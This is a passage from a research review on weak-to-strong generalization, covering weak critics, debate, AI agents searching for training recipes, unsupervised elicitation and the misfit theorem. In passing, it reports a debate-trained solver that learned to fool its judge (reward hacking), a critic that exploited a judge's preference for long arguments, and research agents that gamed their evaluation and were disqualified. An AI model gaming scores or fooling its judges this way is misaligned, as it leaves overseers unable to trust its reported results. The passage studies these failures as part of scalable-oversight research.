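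The 6% figure comes from puzzles that were harder and also used a new type of function, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, but a change in the training data recovered much of it. Pang and Wang mixed in an equal number of puzzles with exactly one correct input. These were not clearly harder than the original puzzles, and they resembled the test less because they asked for only one answer. The model trained on the mixture did about as well on familiar puzzles, but on the harder ones it worked backwards nearly twice as often and was substantially more accurate. Pang and Wang attribute this to each step being more certain when only one input is possible, which makes working backwards more rewarding during training.

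## Weak models as critics and debaters

An evaluator has to judge whether a solution is right, which gets harder as the problems do. A critic may need less ability. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answer, and the strong model then revises it. The weak model only has to suggest something worth checking, and doesn't have to solve the problem, choose between answers or, like Aligner, write the correction itself.

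Suppose a strong model has to count the even three-digit numbers with no repeated digit. It answers 5 × 8 × 8 = 320, using five choices for the last digit (0, 2, 4, 6 or 8), then eight for the first and eight for the middle. A weak critic can't do the count, but it responds with the question "Does anything change when the last digit is 0?" The strong model then corrects its solution to allow nine choices for the first digit in that case. This gives 9 × 8 = 72 numbers ending in 0 and 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 ending in another even digit, for a total of 328.

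Now suppose the strong model had answered 328 and the critic objected that the first digit can't be 0 and can't repeat the last digit, so there are always eight choices for it. This objection is plausible but wrong, because when the last digit is 0 the two rules exclude the same digit, leaving nine choices. If the strong model accepts the objection, it changes its correct answer of 328 to 320.

Jin and colleagues therefore require that a critique not mislead the strong model, though it can be vague or incomplete. This is difficult because a critic that can't solve the problem may be unable to distinguish its sound objections from its unsound ones.

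### Revising with a weak critic

Jin and colleagues first tested weak critics without any training. The weak model read the question and the strong model's answer, then wrote a critique. The strong model revised its answer with the critique in its prompt. They paired Phi-4, a 14B model from Microsoft, with a 3.8B critic from the same family on GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum length. They paired Qwen3-8B with a 1.7B critic on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Both Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, and the critic solved only 40% of the problems by itself.

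The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one of several final answers was correct:

| Test | Method | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | New answers, no critique | 50.5 | 74.8 | 83.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Revised after a critique | 52.0 | 77.3 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | New answers, no critique | 61.6 | 72.3 | 77.8 |
| IFEval | Revised after a critique | 72.1 | 84.6 | 90.8 |
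| AIME | New answers, no critique | 71.7 | 81.7 | 86.7 |
| AIME | Revised after a critique | 75.0 | 81.7 | 90.0 |

Single-answer scores matter most in practice, because when a model gives several answers, someone still has to pick the right one. Critiques raised the single-answer score by 10.5 points on IFEval, but added only about three correct answers out of 198 questions on GPQA and two out of 60 on AIME.

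The experiment lacks the most important control, in which the strong model revises its answer without a critic. In the baseline, the strong model writes a new answer from scratch. Revision can help without a separate critic, as it did for GPT-4 in the Aligner experiments.

Revision also uses the strong model twice for each final answer. If the baseline gets twice as many attempts to compensate, it scores higher on GPQA with eight answers (81.3) than the critic method with four (77.3), but lower with 16 (83.8) than the critic method with eight (86.4). On IFEval, the critic method still scores higher at every budget, so extra sampling can't explain that gain. It might come from a second look at the instructions.

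In another test, Jin and colleagues picked one critique for each question and had Phi-4 use it to revise all of its answers. The "best" critiques had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the "worst" had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and others were picked at random. With 16 answers on IFEval, the scores were 90.9 with the best critiques, 88.5 with random ones and 88.0 with the worst, compared with 77.8 for new answers without a critique. Even the worst critiques produced most of the gain, so much of it probably came from the chance to revise.

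Bad critiques did more harm on GPQA. With four answers, the score was 74.8 without critiques, 80.3 with the best critiques and 68.2 with the worst. Random critiques also lowered it, to 72.2, perhaps because sharing one critique makes the answers more alike.

Small differences in these results mean little. With only one answer there is only one critique to pick, so picking the "best" critique and picking the "worst" should give the same result, but their IFEval scores were 73.8 and 68.3. Either the scores vary by several points between runs, or the researchers selected the critiques differently from how the paper describes.

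### Training the revision into the strong model

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as if it had already received the critique. They call the method on-policy critique distillation. Each round has four steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticises each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer using its critique.
3. The researchers keep a critique if the revised answer is correct and the critique also passes a check for relevance and usefulness.
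4. The strong model trains on its original answers to match the probabilities it would give if it could see the critiques.

If x is the question, y the original answer and f the critique, the loss for each answer is

L = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

y_<t is the answer before token t, and KL measures the difference between the two models' probabilities for the next token. The model on the right is given the critique and stays fixed, while the model on the left is trained to match it. In the counting example, the critique about 0 should make the strong model less likely to write that the first digit always has eight choices. Training then lowers that probability even without a critique.

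The third step enforces the condition that critiques must not mislead, but it needs an answer key to select the critiques the strong model learns from. The paper nonetheless presents the method as suitable for cases where reliable labels may be unavailable. The filter also keeps critiques of correct answers if the revised answer is still correct.

Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval without a critic rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, about two-thirds of the gain from having a critic present. The science results are much weaker. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B's base model on 129 GPQA questions, with a 1.7B base model as critic, and tested it on 121 others. Its average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell back to 39.3% after ten. They report the peak as their result, although finding it required the test answers.

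The paper includes no run in which the strong model learned from its own revisions without a critic, or directly from the answer key. Without those comparisons, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the weak model. (Critic training is also one of the baselines in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.)

### How often critiques help or harm

Jin and colleagues don't count how many wrong answers the critiques corrected and how many right answers they made wrong. A net gain of two AIME problems could come from two corrections and no new errors, or from ten corrections and eight new errors.

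*LEDGE* (2026) does give such a count, but for images. A critic tells an editing model how to fix pictures that don't match their descriptions. When it criticised pictures from a generator it had not trained on, the edits repaired 109 and spoiled 16, which was 1% of those that had been correct. The critic had learned from an oracle that supplied correct instructions, so the ratio is weak evidence of how a weak critic would perform without such help.

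Other experiments suggest that the revising model's ability matters more than the critic's. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares small and large models in each role. Larger critics wrote better critiques, but the revised answers hardly improved on average. Larger revising models made much better use of the same critiques. This is encouraging for weak critics, but we would expect the same results if the revising model made most of the improvements without help from the critique.

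*Critique-RL* (2025) reports that a trained 7B critic improved the answers of a 72B model, though by less than it improved smaller models' answers. A 7B critic also raised the scores of a stronger 7B reasoning model from 84.6% to 86.6% on MATH problems and from 21.6% to 30.4% on TheoremQA, a test of university-level problems. On TheoremQA, the critic correctly judged whether an answer was right only 51% of the time. The critic may therefore have helped despite being an unreliable judge, or the gain may have come mainly from giving the model a second attempt.

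Developers can also train critics to avoid misleading advice by rewarding them based on how good the revised answer is. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the critic comments on a program, another model rewrites it, and software checks the new version by running it. This method again requires a reliable test of the final answer.

### Debate as help for a weak supervisor

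In debate, strong models usually provide the criticism and a weaker model judges it. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used debates to produce better weak labels. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, argue for opposite answers to each question over three turns.
2. Qwen-7B, the weak supervisor, trains on half of the questions with the debate transcripts and the correct answers.
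3. Four weak supervisors, each trained with a different set of debates, label the other half, and the researchers average their predictions.
4. Qwen-14B trains on the averaged labels.

The debates add no outside information, because the arguments come from the same model that later becomes the student. Debate could still help if a false claim is easier to refute than to defend, because the weak supervisor could then extract what the strong model knows without trusting either side.

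These are the accuracies in per cent. The three middle columns are all scores of the strong student:

| Test | Weak floor | Plain fine-tuning | One supervisor with debates | Four supervisors with different debates | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH (human preferences) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

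The full method raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points over plain fine-tuning. The gain looks much larger in PGR, which rose from 44% to 76% on SciQ, because the floor and ceiling there are only 3.4 points apart. On AnthropicHH, the PGR of 70% is meaningless because even the ceiling is barely better than guessing between two options.

Debate with a single weak supervisor added at most 0.2 points, so most of the gain came from combining four supervisors. But four supervisors that used the same debates did barely better than one. Lang and colleagues conclude that the variety of arguments matters, but they did not test a varied group of supervisors without debates.

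### The earlier attempt

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, had already found that a varied group of weak models can help without debates. They trained seven copies of GPT-2-medium on different random samples of SciQ data. Combining the copies' predictions raised the weak labels' accuracy from 69.4% to 71.4%, and a GPT-2-XL student's from 73.0% to 73.8%. This gain is about as large as those from debate, although the models and starting scores differed.

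Sang and colleagues also had a strong model assist the weak supervisor in two ways. A 7B Qwen base model either wrote background information about each question or debated itself, and a 1.8B chat model then labelled the answer as correct or incorrect. These are the SciQ results:

| Help for the weak supervisor | Weak supervisor | Strong student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 82.6 |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7 | 82.2 |
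| Background information | 74.9 | 84.8 |
| Background information, 11 runs combined | 76.8 | 85.1 |

Debate made the labels slightly worse, and one example shows how. The small model had to judge whether "hydrogen" correctly answered a question about what organic chemistry studies. It correctly rejected this answer when it saw only the question. It then accepted hydrogen after reading an argument for it, that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living things, and an argument against it, that organic chemistry studies compounds containing carbon.

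Debate may have worked better for Lang and colleagues because their weak supervisor was larger and had trained on transcripts with correct answers, so it could learn which kinds of argument to distrust. Their paper includes a similar misleading argument, in which a debater insists that electromagnets are too weak to lift scrap iron. The other debater replies that electromagnets do lift magnetic materials but offers no evidence, so the judge still needs some knowledge of its own.

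### When a judge benefits from a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a judge that has not been trained on debates. A strong model proposed solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles, a second copy of that model criticised them, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. Debate improved judging for three of five pairs of models, compared with giving the judge only the proposer's defence, and made no difference for the other two.

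In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Debate helped these judges mainly by stopping them from accepting wrong answers. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

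This result is consistent with the case for weak critics, because a judge has to reach the correct verdict, while a critic may help a strong model revise its answer just by prompting it to recheck. But the result suggests that the strong model should check a weak critic's claims before acting on them.

The critic may also learn to mislead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The trained model played both solver and critic. The solver's reward was the share of eight judgments that accepted its answer, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

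Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high for much longer. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers only to measure the results of debate training, so the result is better evidence than most that a weaker model's judgments can improve a stronger one. But debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may explain part of the delay before accuracy fell.

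In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for good explanations.

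## The search for better training recipes, by hand and by AI agents

EleutherAI compared many small changes to the 2023 procedure under the same conditions, whereas most of the methods so far began with one idea that was tested on a few datasets. Qwen1.5-0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B on 21 datasets that left the student room to improve, and the student beat its supervisor on all of them. EleutherAI chose when to stop training by checking each student against a separate set of weak labels, so information about the correct answers reached the students only through the supervisor.

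None of the changes helped consistently. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of Llama was then trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no reliable gain. Ye and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced labels without first comparing the old and new answers.

EleutherAI also tried three changes to the training loss. The confidence loss from the 2023 experiment beat the standard loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.135). Another version used the student's own probabilities without rounding them, and a third trained only on examples the student was unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than the standard loss.

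The remaining experiments used probes trained to predict the weak labels from Llama's activations. One was a logistic regression, and another took a vote among the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. A simple probe should have trouble reproducing mistakes in the labels that don't match how the strong model represents the examples. EleutherAI used the probes' predictions as final answers, as replacement labels, and as a filter that dropped the 10% of examples on which probe and weak label disagreed most. All three uses generally did worse than ordinary weak-label training, though the probes beat the student on a few datasets.

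EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. A good recipe may also have to suit its dataset, in which case one setting for all 21 was bound to do poorly. Finding a recipe for each dataset takes many experiments, and researchers have begun to give this work to AI agents.

### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen and colleagues used agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Each agent could write code, train models, read the results and choose its next experiment. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base.

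The agents worked on chat preferences, where the student predicts which of two answers people preferred. Wen and colleagues held back two other tasks, checking solutions to math problems and checking computer programs, to test whether the agents' methods would transfer. As in 2023, the supervisor first trained on correct labels for a separate part of each dataset. The test questions came partly from the same source as the training data and partly from different or harder collections.

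Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, eliciting the student's knowledge without a supervisor, and using reinforcement learning to train the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

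The comparison gave the agents an advantage. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would spend 112 hours in total, and these two were tuning existing methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents also started with the researchers' code. People have designed recipes with higher PGRs on other data. For example, the selective method of Lang and colleagues reached between 0.15 and 0.71, depending on the test and supervisor. The result is good evidence that cheap, large-scale search works on this problem, but it doesn't show that agents have better ideas than people.

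Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, mostly forms of self-training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, puts the undirected agents' score at almost three times the human baseline, far below 0.97. Agents were also less effective when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps, because they ran full experiments before trying an idea in a small test.

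Wen and colleagues describe five of the discovered methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that reached 0.97. One of the simplest trains the student on the half of the examples about which the supervisor is most confident, then continues on the full dataset at half the learning rate. Its PGR was 0.68. Training on confident labels was already one of the human baselines, so either the second phase matters a great deal or much of the improvement came from having far more chances to tune the details.

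### Weak labels as noisy readings

One method, which reached a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as an unreliable measurement of the correct answer. When the supervisor chooses between answers A and B, the method takes into account how often the supervisor is wrong and how likely each answer was to be correct before the supervisor chose.

The first input is a prior, π, the probability that answer A is better before considering the weak label. To estimate it, the method prompts the untrained strong model for its preference using several wordings, each with the two answers in both orders, and combines the results. Three wordings, for example, would give six results to combine.

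The second ingredient is the supervisor's reliability. Let t be the probability that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and f the probability that it picks A when B is better. If it has picked A, Bayes' rule gives

P(A is better | supervisor picked A) = t · π / (t · π + f · (1 − π))

Suppose that the strong model gives A a 20% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks A. On examples like this one, it picks A 75% of the time when A is better and 35% of the time when B is better. The new label is

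0.75 × 0.2 / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.43 ≈ 0.35

The supervisor's choice raises the probability of A from 0.20 to 0.35, but the label still favours B. If the supervisor picked A in only 10% of the cases where B was correct, the probability of A would be 0.15 / 0.23, or about 0.65, and the label would favour A. If it picked A equally often whether A or B was correct, its choice would carry no information and the label would stay at 0.20.

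The method has no correct labels from which to count the supervisor's mistakes. Instead, it estimates t and f for each example from four features: the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree. According to the model, the supervisor picks A with probability t · π + f · (1 − π), and the method chooses the settings that make the observed weak labels most likely. (The agreement feature is circular, because it already depends on the weak label that the formula is supposed to predict. The method is therefore not strict probability theory.)

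The method makes a further adjustment to the new labels' confidence, then trains the student on them. The student's predictions should now be better than the untrained model's, so the method uses them to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability and recalculate every label. Suppose that training on other examples has raised the student's probability for A from 0.2 to 0.4, and that t and f stay the same. The label becomes 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.21), or about 0.59, and now favours A. The method runs this cycle twice. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the statistical term for alternating between estimating hidden values and refitting a model, and Wen and colleagues call this method EM Posterior.

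*DC-W2S* (2026), a paper on supervising models for biology, traces the basic idea of removing noise from conflicting labels back to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979. The new part is using a strong model's untrained predictions as the prior. This is also the main weakness, because the method infers the supervisor's errors largely from where the supervisor and the strong model disagree. If the strong model has a consistent bias, such as favouring long answers, the method may count the supervisor's correct choices as mistakes.

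### Labels that fit the student's representation

Another method, overlap density, leaves the weak labels unchanged and discards half of the examples. It reached a PGR of 0.75. The untrained strong model turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together. The method then gives every example four scores:

1. A simple classifier learns to predict weak labels from the embeddings of other examples. The score is high if it can predict this example's label too.
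2. The next score is the share of the example's nearest neighbours that have the same weak label.
3. Examples in crowded regions, with many close neighbours, score higher than isolated ones.
4. Examples score highest if the supervisor was fairly confident but not certain, with a probability of about 0.89 for its choice.

The method puts these scores on a common scale, adds them with different weights and keeps the top-scoring half of the examples, with equal numbers of each label. The student then trains on these examples with ordinary fine-tuning.

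Suppose a weak model labels A as better, and 9 of the 10 nearest examples have the same label. The label fits a pattern that the strong model already represents, so the student can learn it easily. If only 2 of the 10 have the same label, it is more likely to be a mistake. But systematic mistakes, such as always preferring the longer answer, can pass the filter if the strong model's embeddings also reflect length.

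Wen and colleagues call overlap density "alien", meaning that people might not have thought of it. But its first two scores closely resemble EleutherAI's filters, which also used a logistic classifier and a vote among neighbours, and which made training worse. The agents' version discards half of the data instead of a tenth, adds two more scores and balances the labels. The agents also benefited from scoring their method repeatedly on one dataset, while EleutherAI used similar settings on 21 datasets. Together, the two results suggest that such filters need careful tuning, which is difficult without correct labels.

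*Trust Functions* (2026) also chooses which weak labels to trust, but its filter uses the weak teacher's internal representations. Such a filter could in principle detect when the teacher is unsure, even if its stated confidence is high.

### How well the recipes transfer

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to the other tasks, allowing changes to numerical settings but not the addition or removal of parts. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was about double the best human-tuned result on that task. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on answers the strong model gave without training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

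A trial at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, also brought little improvement. The score on a test of chat preferences rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The technical report says the method was EM Posterior, whereas Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method. If the technical report is right, the trial didn't test the 0.97 method, so we can't conclude from it whether that method would work on a production model. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says in its headline that the results "vanished in production", which is too strong for one trial of one method.

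Wen and colleagues blame the strong model's preferences, which were too weak to correct the labels. If π is 0.5 for every example, the earlier values of t and f give a new label of 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.35), or about 0.68, when the supervisor picks A. The new label still follows the supervisor's choice, but with less certainty. The researchers had asked Sonnet's base model to answer A or B with a single token, and suggest that letting it reason first might produce a more useful prior.

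The scoring system is a more basic problem. The agents had no direct access to the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods. If 100 recipes all had a true PGR of 0.70 and random variation moved each score by about 0.05, the best of the 100 would score about 0.83 on average, despite being no better than the others. The agents also gamed the evaluation in several ways, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

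The mathematics result suggests that lucky scores can't explain the whole improvement, because the agents had developed the method on chat preferences. But calculating PGR requires correct labels, so the search used information from them even though the students did not train on them. The search also used ideas from Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than either Qwen model. EleutherAI had argued that any use of weak supervision on superhuman models would need a reliable way to test recipes, since some help on one task and hurt on another.

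### Elicitation without a supervisor

The agents' methods rely so much on the strong model that the supervisor may hardly be necessary. The clearest example is the method with a PGR of 0.93, which first searches the strong model's activations for a direction along which swapping answers A and B reverses the verdict. This technique, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no labels, but it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "A is better". The method then picks the end that matches most of the weak labels.

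The student then trains for one pass on weak labels, mostly those that agree with the CCS verdicts. After that, the method tries small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make its predictions both confident and consistent. If p is the probability that A beats B, and q the probability that B beats A when the order is reversed, the reward is

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) · |2p − 1|

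With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, this is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The reward uses no labels, so a student that always preferred the worse answer with full confidence would get the maximum. The student therefore has to learn to favor better answers from the weak labels before this stage begins.

An earlier study removed the supervisor altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that make sense together to the strong model. It tries to maximise

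U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The first part is large if the model can predict each label yᵢ for example xᵢ after seeing the other labelled examples in its prompt. The second part penalises impossible combinations, such as marking two different answers to one arithmetic problem as correct. Without that penalty, giving every example the same label could score well.

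ICM starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It adds another example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, which helps it escape poor early choices, but it does this less often as the search goes on. It can also relabel old examples.

The next table compares Llama models trained on labels from three sources. The scores are percentages of correct judgments.

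| Task | Dataset's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking GSM8K solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca (which answer is better) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM could beat the Alpaca labels because they came from individual people and contained mistakes. On the gender task, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so weak human labels would have represented the model's ability badly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for a version of Claude Sonnet 4. A reward model from Anthropic's production system scored the resulting assistant the same on average as one trained with human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

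In January 2026, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, found that the tests on which ICM looked nearly as good as correct labels were easier than they seemed. Just putting examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. A simple method that reused the model's own predictions as examples, after removing contradictions, recovered 83% to 100%. Much of the benefit of examples evidently came from showing the model what the task was, as with Gemma's solutions in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

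Shrivastava and colleagues also found that ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA groups answers according to their correct labels, so information about those labels leaked into a supposedly unsupervised experiment. When they ran the published code on Alpaca with the original settings, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, but the simple unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to near-chance accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that large training runs probably teach the model something new, which elicitation can't do. They didn't test ICM at that scale.

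A supervisor is also necessary when the model can't infer what people want. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this with a test in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found the same problem with a more natural task. When the prompt asked whether political statements were accurate, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

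Weak labels could help with this even if many are wrong, as long as they point to the right concept. Their coherence matters as well as their accuracy. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) compares ICM labels with equally accurate but less coherent ones as examples in a prompt. The ICM labels worked better on all four datasets, by about eight percentage points on two opinion surveys. This supports favoring labels that fit the student's existing representation, as overlap density does, though such labels can still be wrong.

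In the April 2026 study, the supervisor probably contributed more than this comparison with ICM suggests. One of the four baselines was a simple form of elicitation without a supervisor, and it reached a PGR of at most 0.23 on chat preferences. The most useful control would be to run the discovered methods with only a handful of weak labels. If the method that scored 0.93 still worked, the supervisor would be needed for little more than choosing between the two ends of the CCS direction.

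### Follow-up research

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the April result, although the code and datasets are public. The closest follow-up is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from an Anthropic team that overlaps with the April one. It used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The study had no weak supervisor, so it could not measure PGR, but it tested automated search more carefully than the April study did.

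Agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored their models on three to five benchmarks and kept another hidden. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. The April study's results may not generalise either, because its agents optimised for one dataset.

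The new study's findings on variety differ from those of the April study. The range of ideas that agents tried was not clearly related to their progress, and giving five agents different starting ideas supplied by human researchers didn't help. Assigned directions may have mattered less because these agents used a newer model, or because they began by reading a shared survey of earlier methods.

The agents' best methods also beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues note that the agents' score is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 attempts. The paper also has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which limits the claim to problems with established tests.

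Anthropic hopes to go further by using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to judge research that has no clear score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this may be difficult because much of alignment research consists of judgments that people often get wrong, such as how far a test result applies to a deployed model. Training agents to win human approval for such work would leave mostly the errors people are least likely to notice. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that they are right.

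## Why a student can surpass its teacher, and what that requires

Researchers can search over training recipes and find one that works without learning why the student doesn't just copy its teacher's mistakes. Since 2023, they have proposed several mathematical explanations, each identifying something that prevents this copying, such as a limit on what the student can represent.

### The misfit theorem

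Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied models that predict a number, such as a molecule's solubility. In pretraining, each model learns to turn its input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Fine-tuning changes only a simple final layer that converts the representation into a prediction. The strong student differs from its weak teacher in having a better representation.

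They measure error by the average squared difference from the correct answers. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the weak labels. Their theorem is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The student therefore improves on its teacher by at least as much as it fails to fit the teacher's labels. This requires three conditions:

1. The set of functions the student can learn is convex. If it can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them, as a linear final layer can.
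2. The set contains the truth, so some setting of the final layer would give every correct answer.
3. Training finds the function in the set that fits the weak labels best over all possible data, not just over a finite sample.

Suppose that there are only two questions, with correct answers 1 and 0, which we can draw as the point (1, 0). The teacher answers 0.6 and 0.5, or (0.6, 0.5). The student's representation forces its second answer to be 0, so it can only reach points on the horizontal axis. The closest of these to the teacher is (0.6, 0), and training stops there. Adding up the squared differences gives

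- teacher's error: 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41
- misfit: 0.5² = 0.25
- student's error: 0.4² = 0.16

The student's error is exactly 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. The student copied the teacher's mistake on the first question but not the one on the second, because it was able to reproduce only the first mistake.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The student's point is the closest reachable point to the teacher, and convexity guarantees that every point between it and the truth is also reachable. Moving from the student's point towards the truth therefore cannot bring the student closer to the teacher, so the angle at the student's point, between the directions to the teacher and to the truth, must be at least 90°. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. Here the square of the longest side is the teacher's error, which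 is therefore at least the misfit plus the student's error.

On a straight line the angle is exactly 90°, so the gain equals the misfit. The gain can also exceed the misfit. If the student's first answer could not go below 0.7, training would stop at (0.7, 0). The misfit would be 0.26 and the student's error would fall to 0.09, a gain of 0.32.

Now suppose the student can give any answer to either question. It can then match the teacher's answers of (0.6, 0.5) exactly, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. A more flexible student is not necessarily better, because to surpass its teacher it must be able to represent the truth but not all of the teacher's mistakes.

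Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data, three sets of molecules and two text tasks: grading essays by English learners and rating French reviews of public services. The gain generally followed the misfit closely, including in simulations that broke the convexity condition by adding a nonlinear function after the final layer. The largest text model had only 335 million parameters, and all the models predicted scores instead of writing answers, so these tests differ greatly from the training of a modern assistant.

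### When disagreement means that the student is wrong

The condition that the student can represent the truth is easy to overlook. If we keep the same teacher and student but change the correct answers from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), the errors trade places:

| Correct answers | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

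In the second case, the teacher was right about the second question and the student could not learn the answer. The misfit now equals the amount by which the student falls short of its teacher. A developer who sees only the weak labels and the student's answers cannot tell the two cases apart, so disagreement alone is not evidence that the student is right.

Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal in simulations by using an 8-layer network as the teacher and a 2-layer network as the student. The student did worse than its teacher by about the amount of the misfit. The same thing happened in the original arrangement, with the 2-layer network as teacher, when the networks learned their representations from 5 tasks with 250 examples each instead of 10 tasks with 2,000 each. With so little data, the larger network learned the worse representation, so size alone does not determine which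 model is stronger.

The guarantee is weaker for a student that can get close to the truth but not reach it. If ε is the smallest error it could achieve, the bound on its error grows by a term proportional to √ε. An unavoidable error of 0.01 adds a term proportional to 0.1, which could cancel a modest gain over the teacher. Limited training data adds further terms to the bound.

The researchers also suggest using the theorem to choose among students trained by different teachers, by picking the student for which the teacher's error minus the misfit is lowest. This picked the best of eight students on two of the three molecule datasets. On the third, it picked a student with an error of 5.00 when the best had 3.84. On one dataset, the calculated upper limit for the chosen student's error was −0.89. A squared error cannot be negative, so the theorem's conditions clearly did not hold exactly.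 The rule also requires the teacher's true error, and a developer with enough correct labels to measure that could test the students directly.

### Choosing between answers

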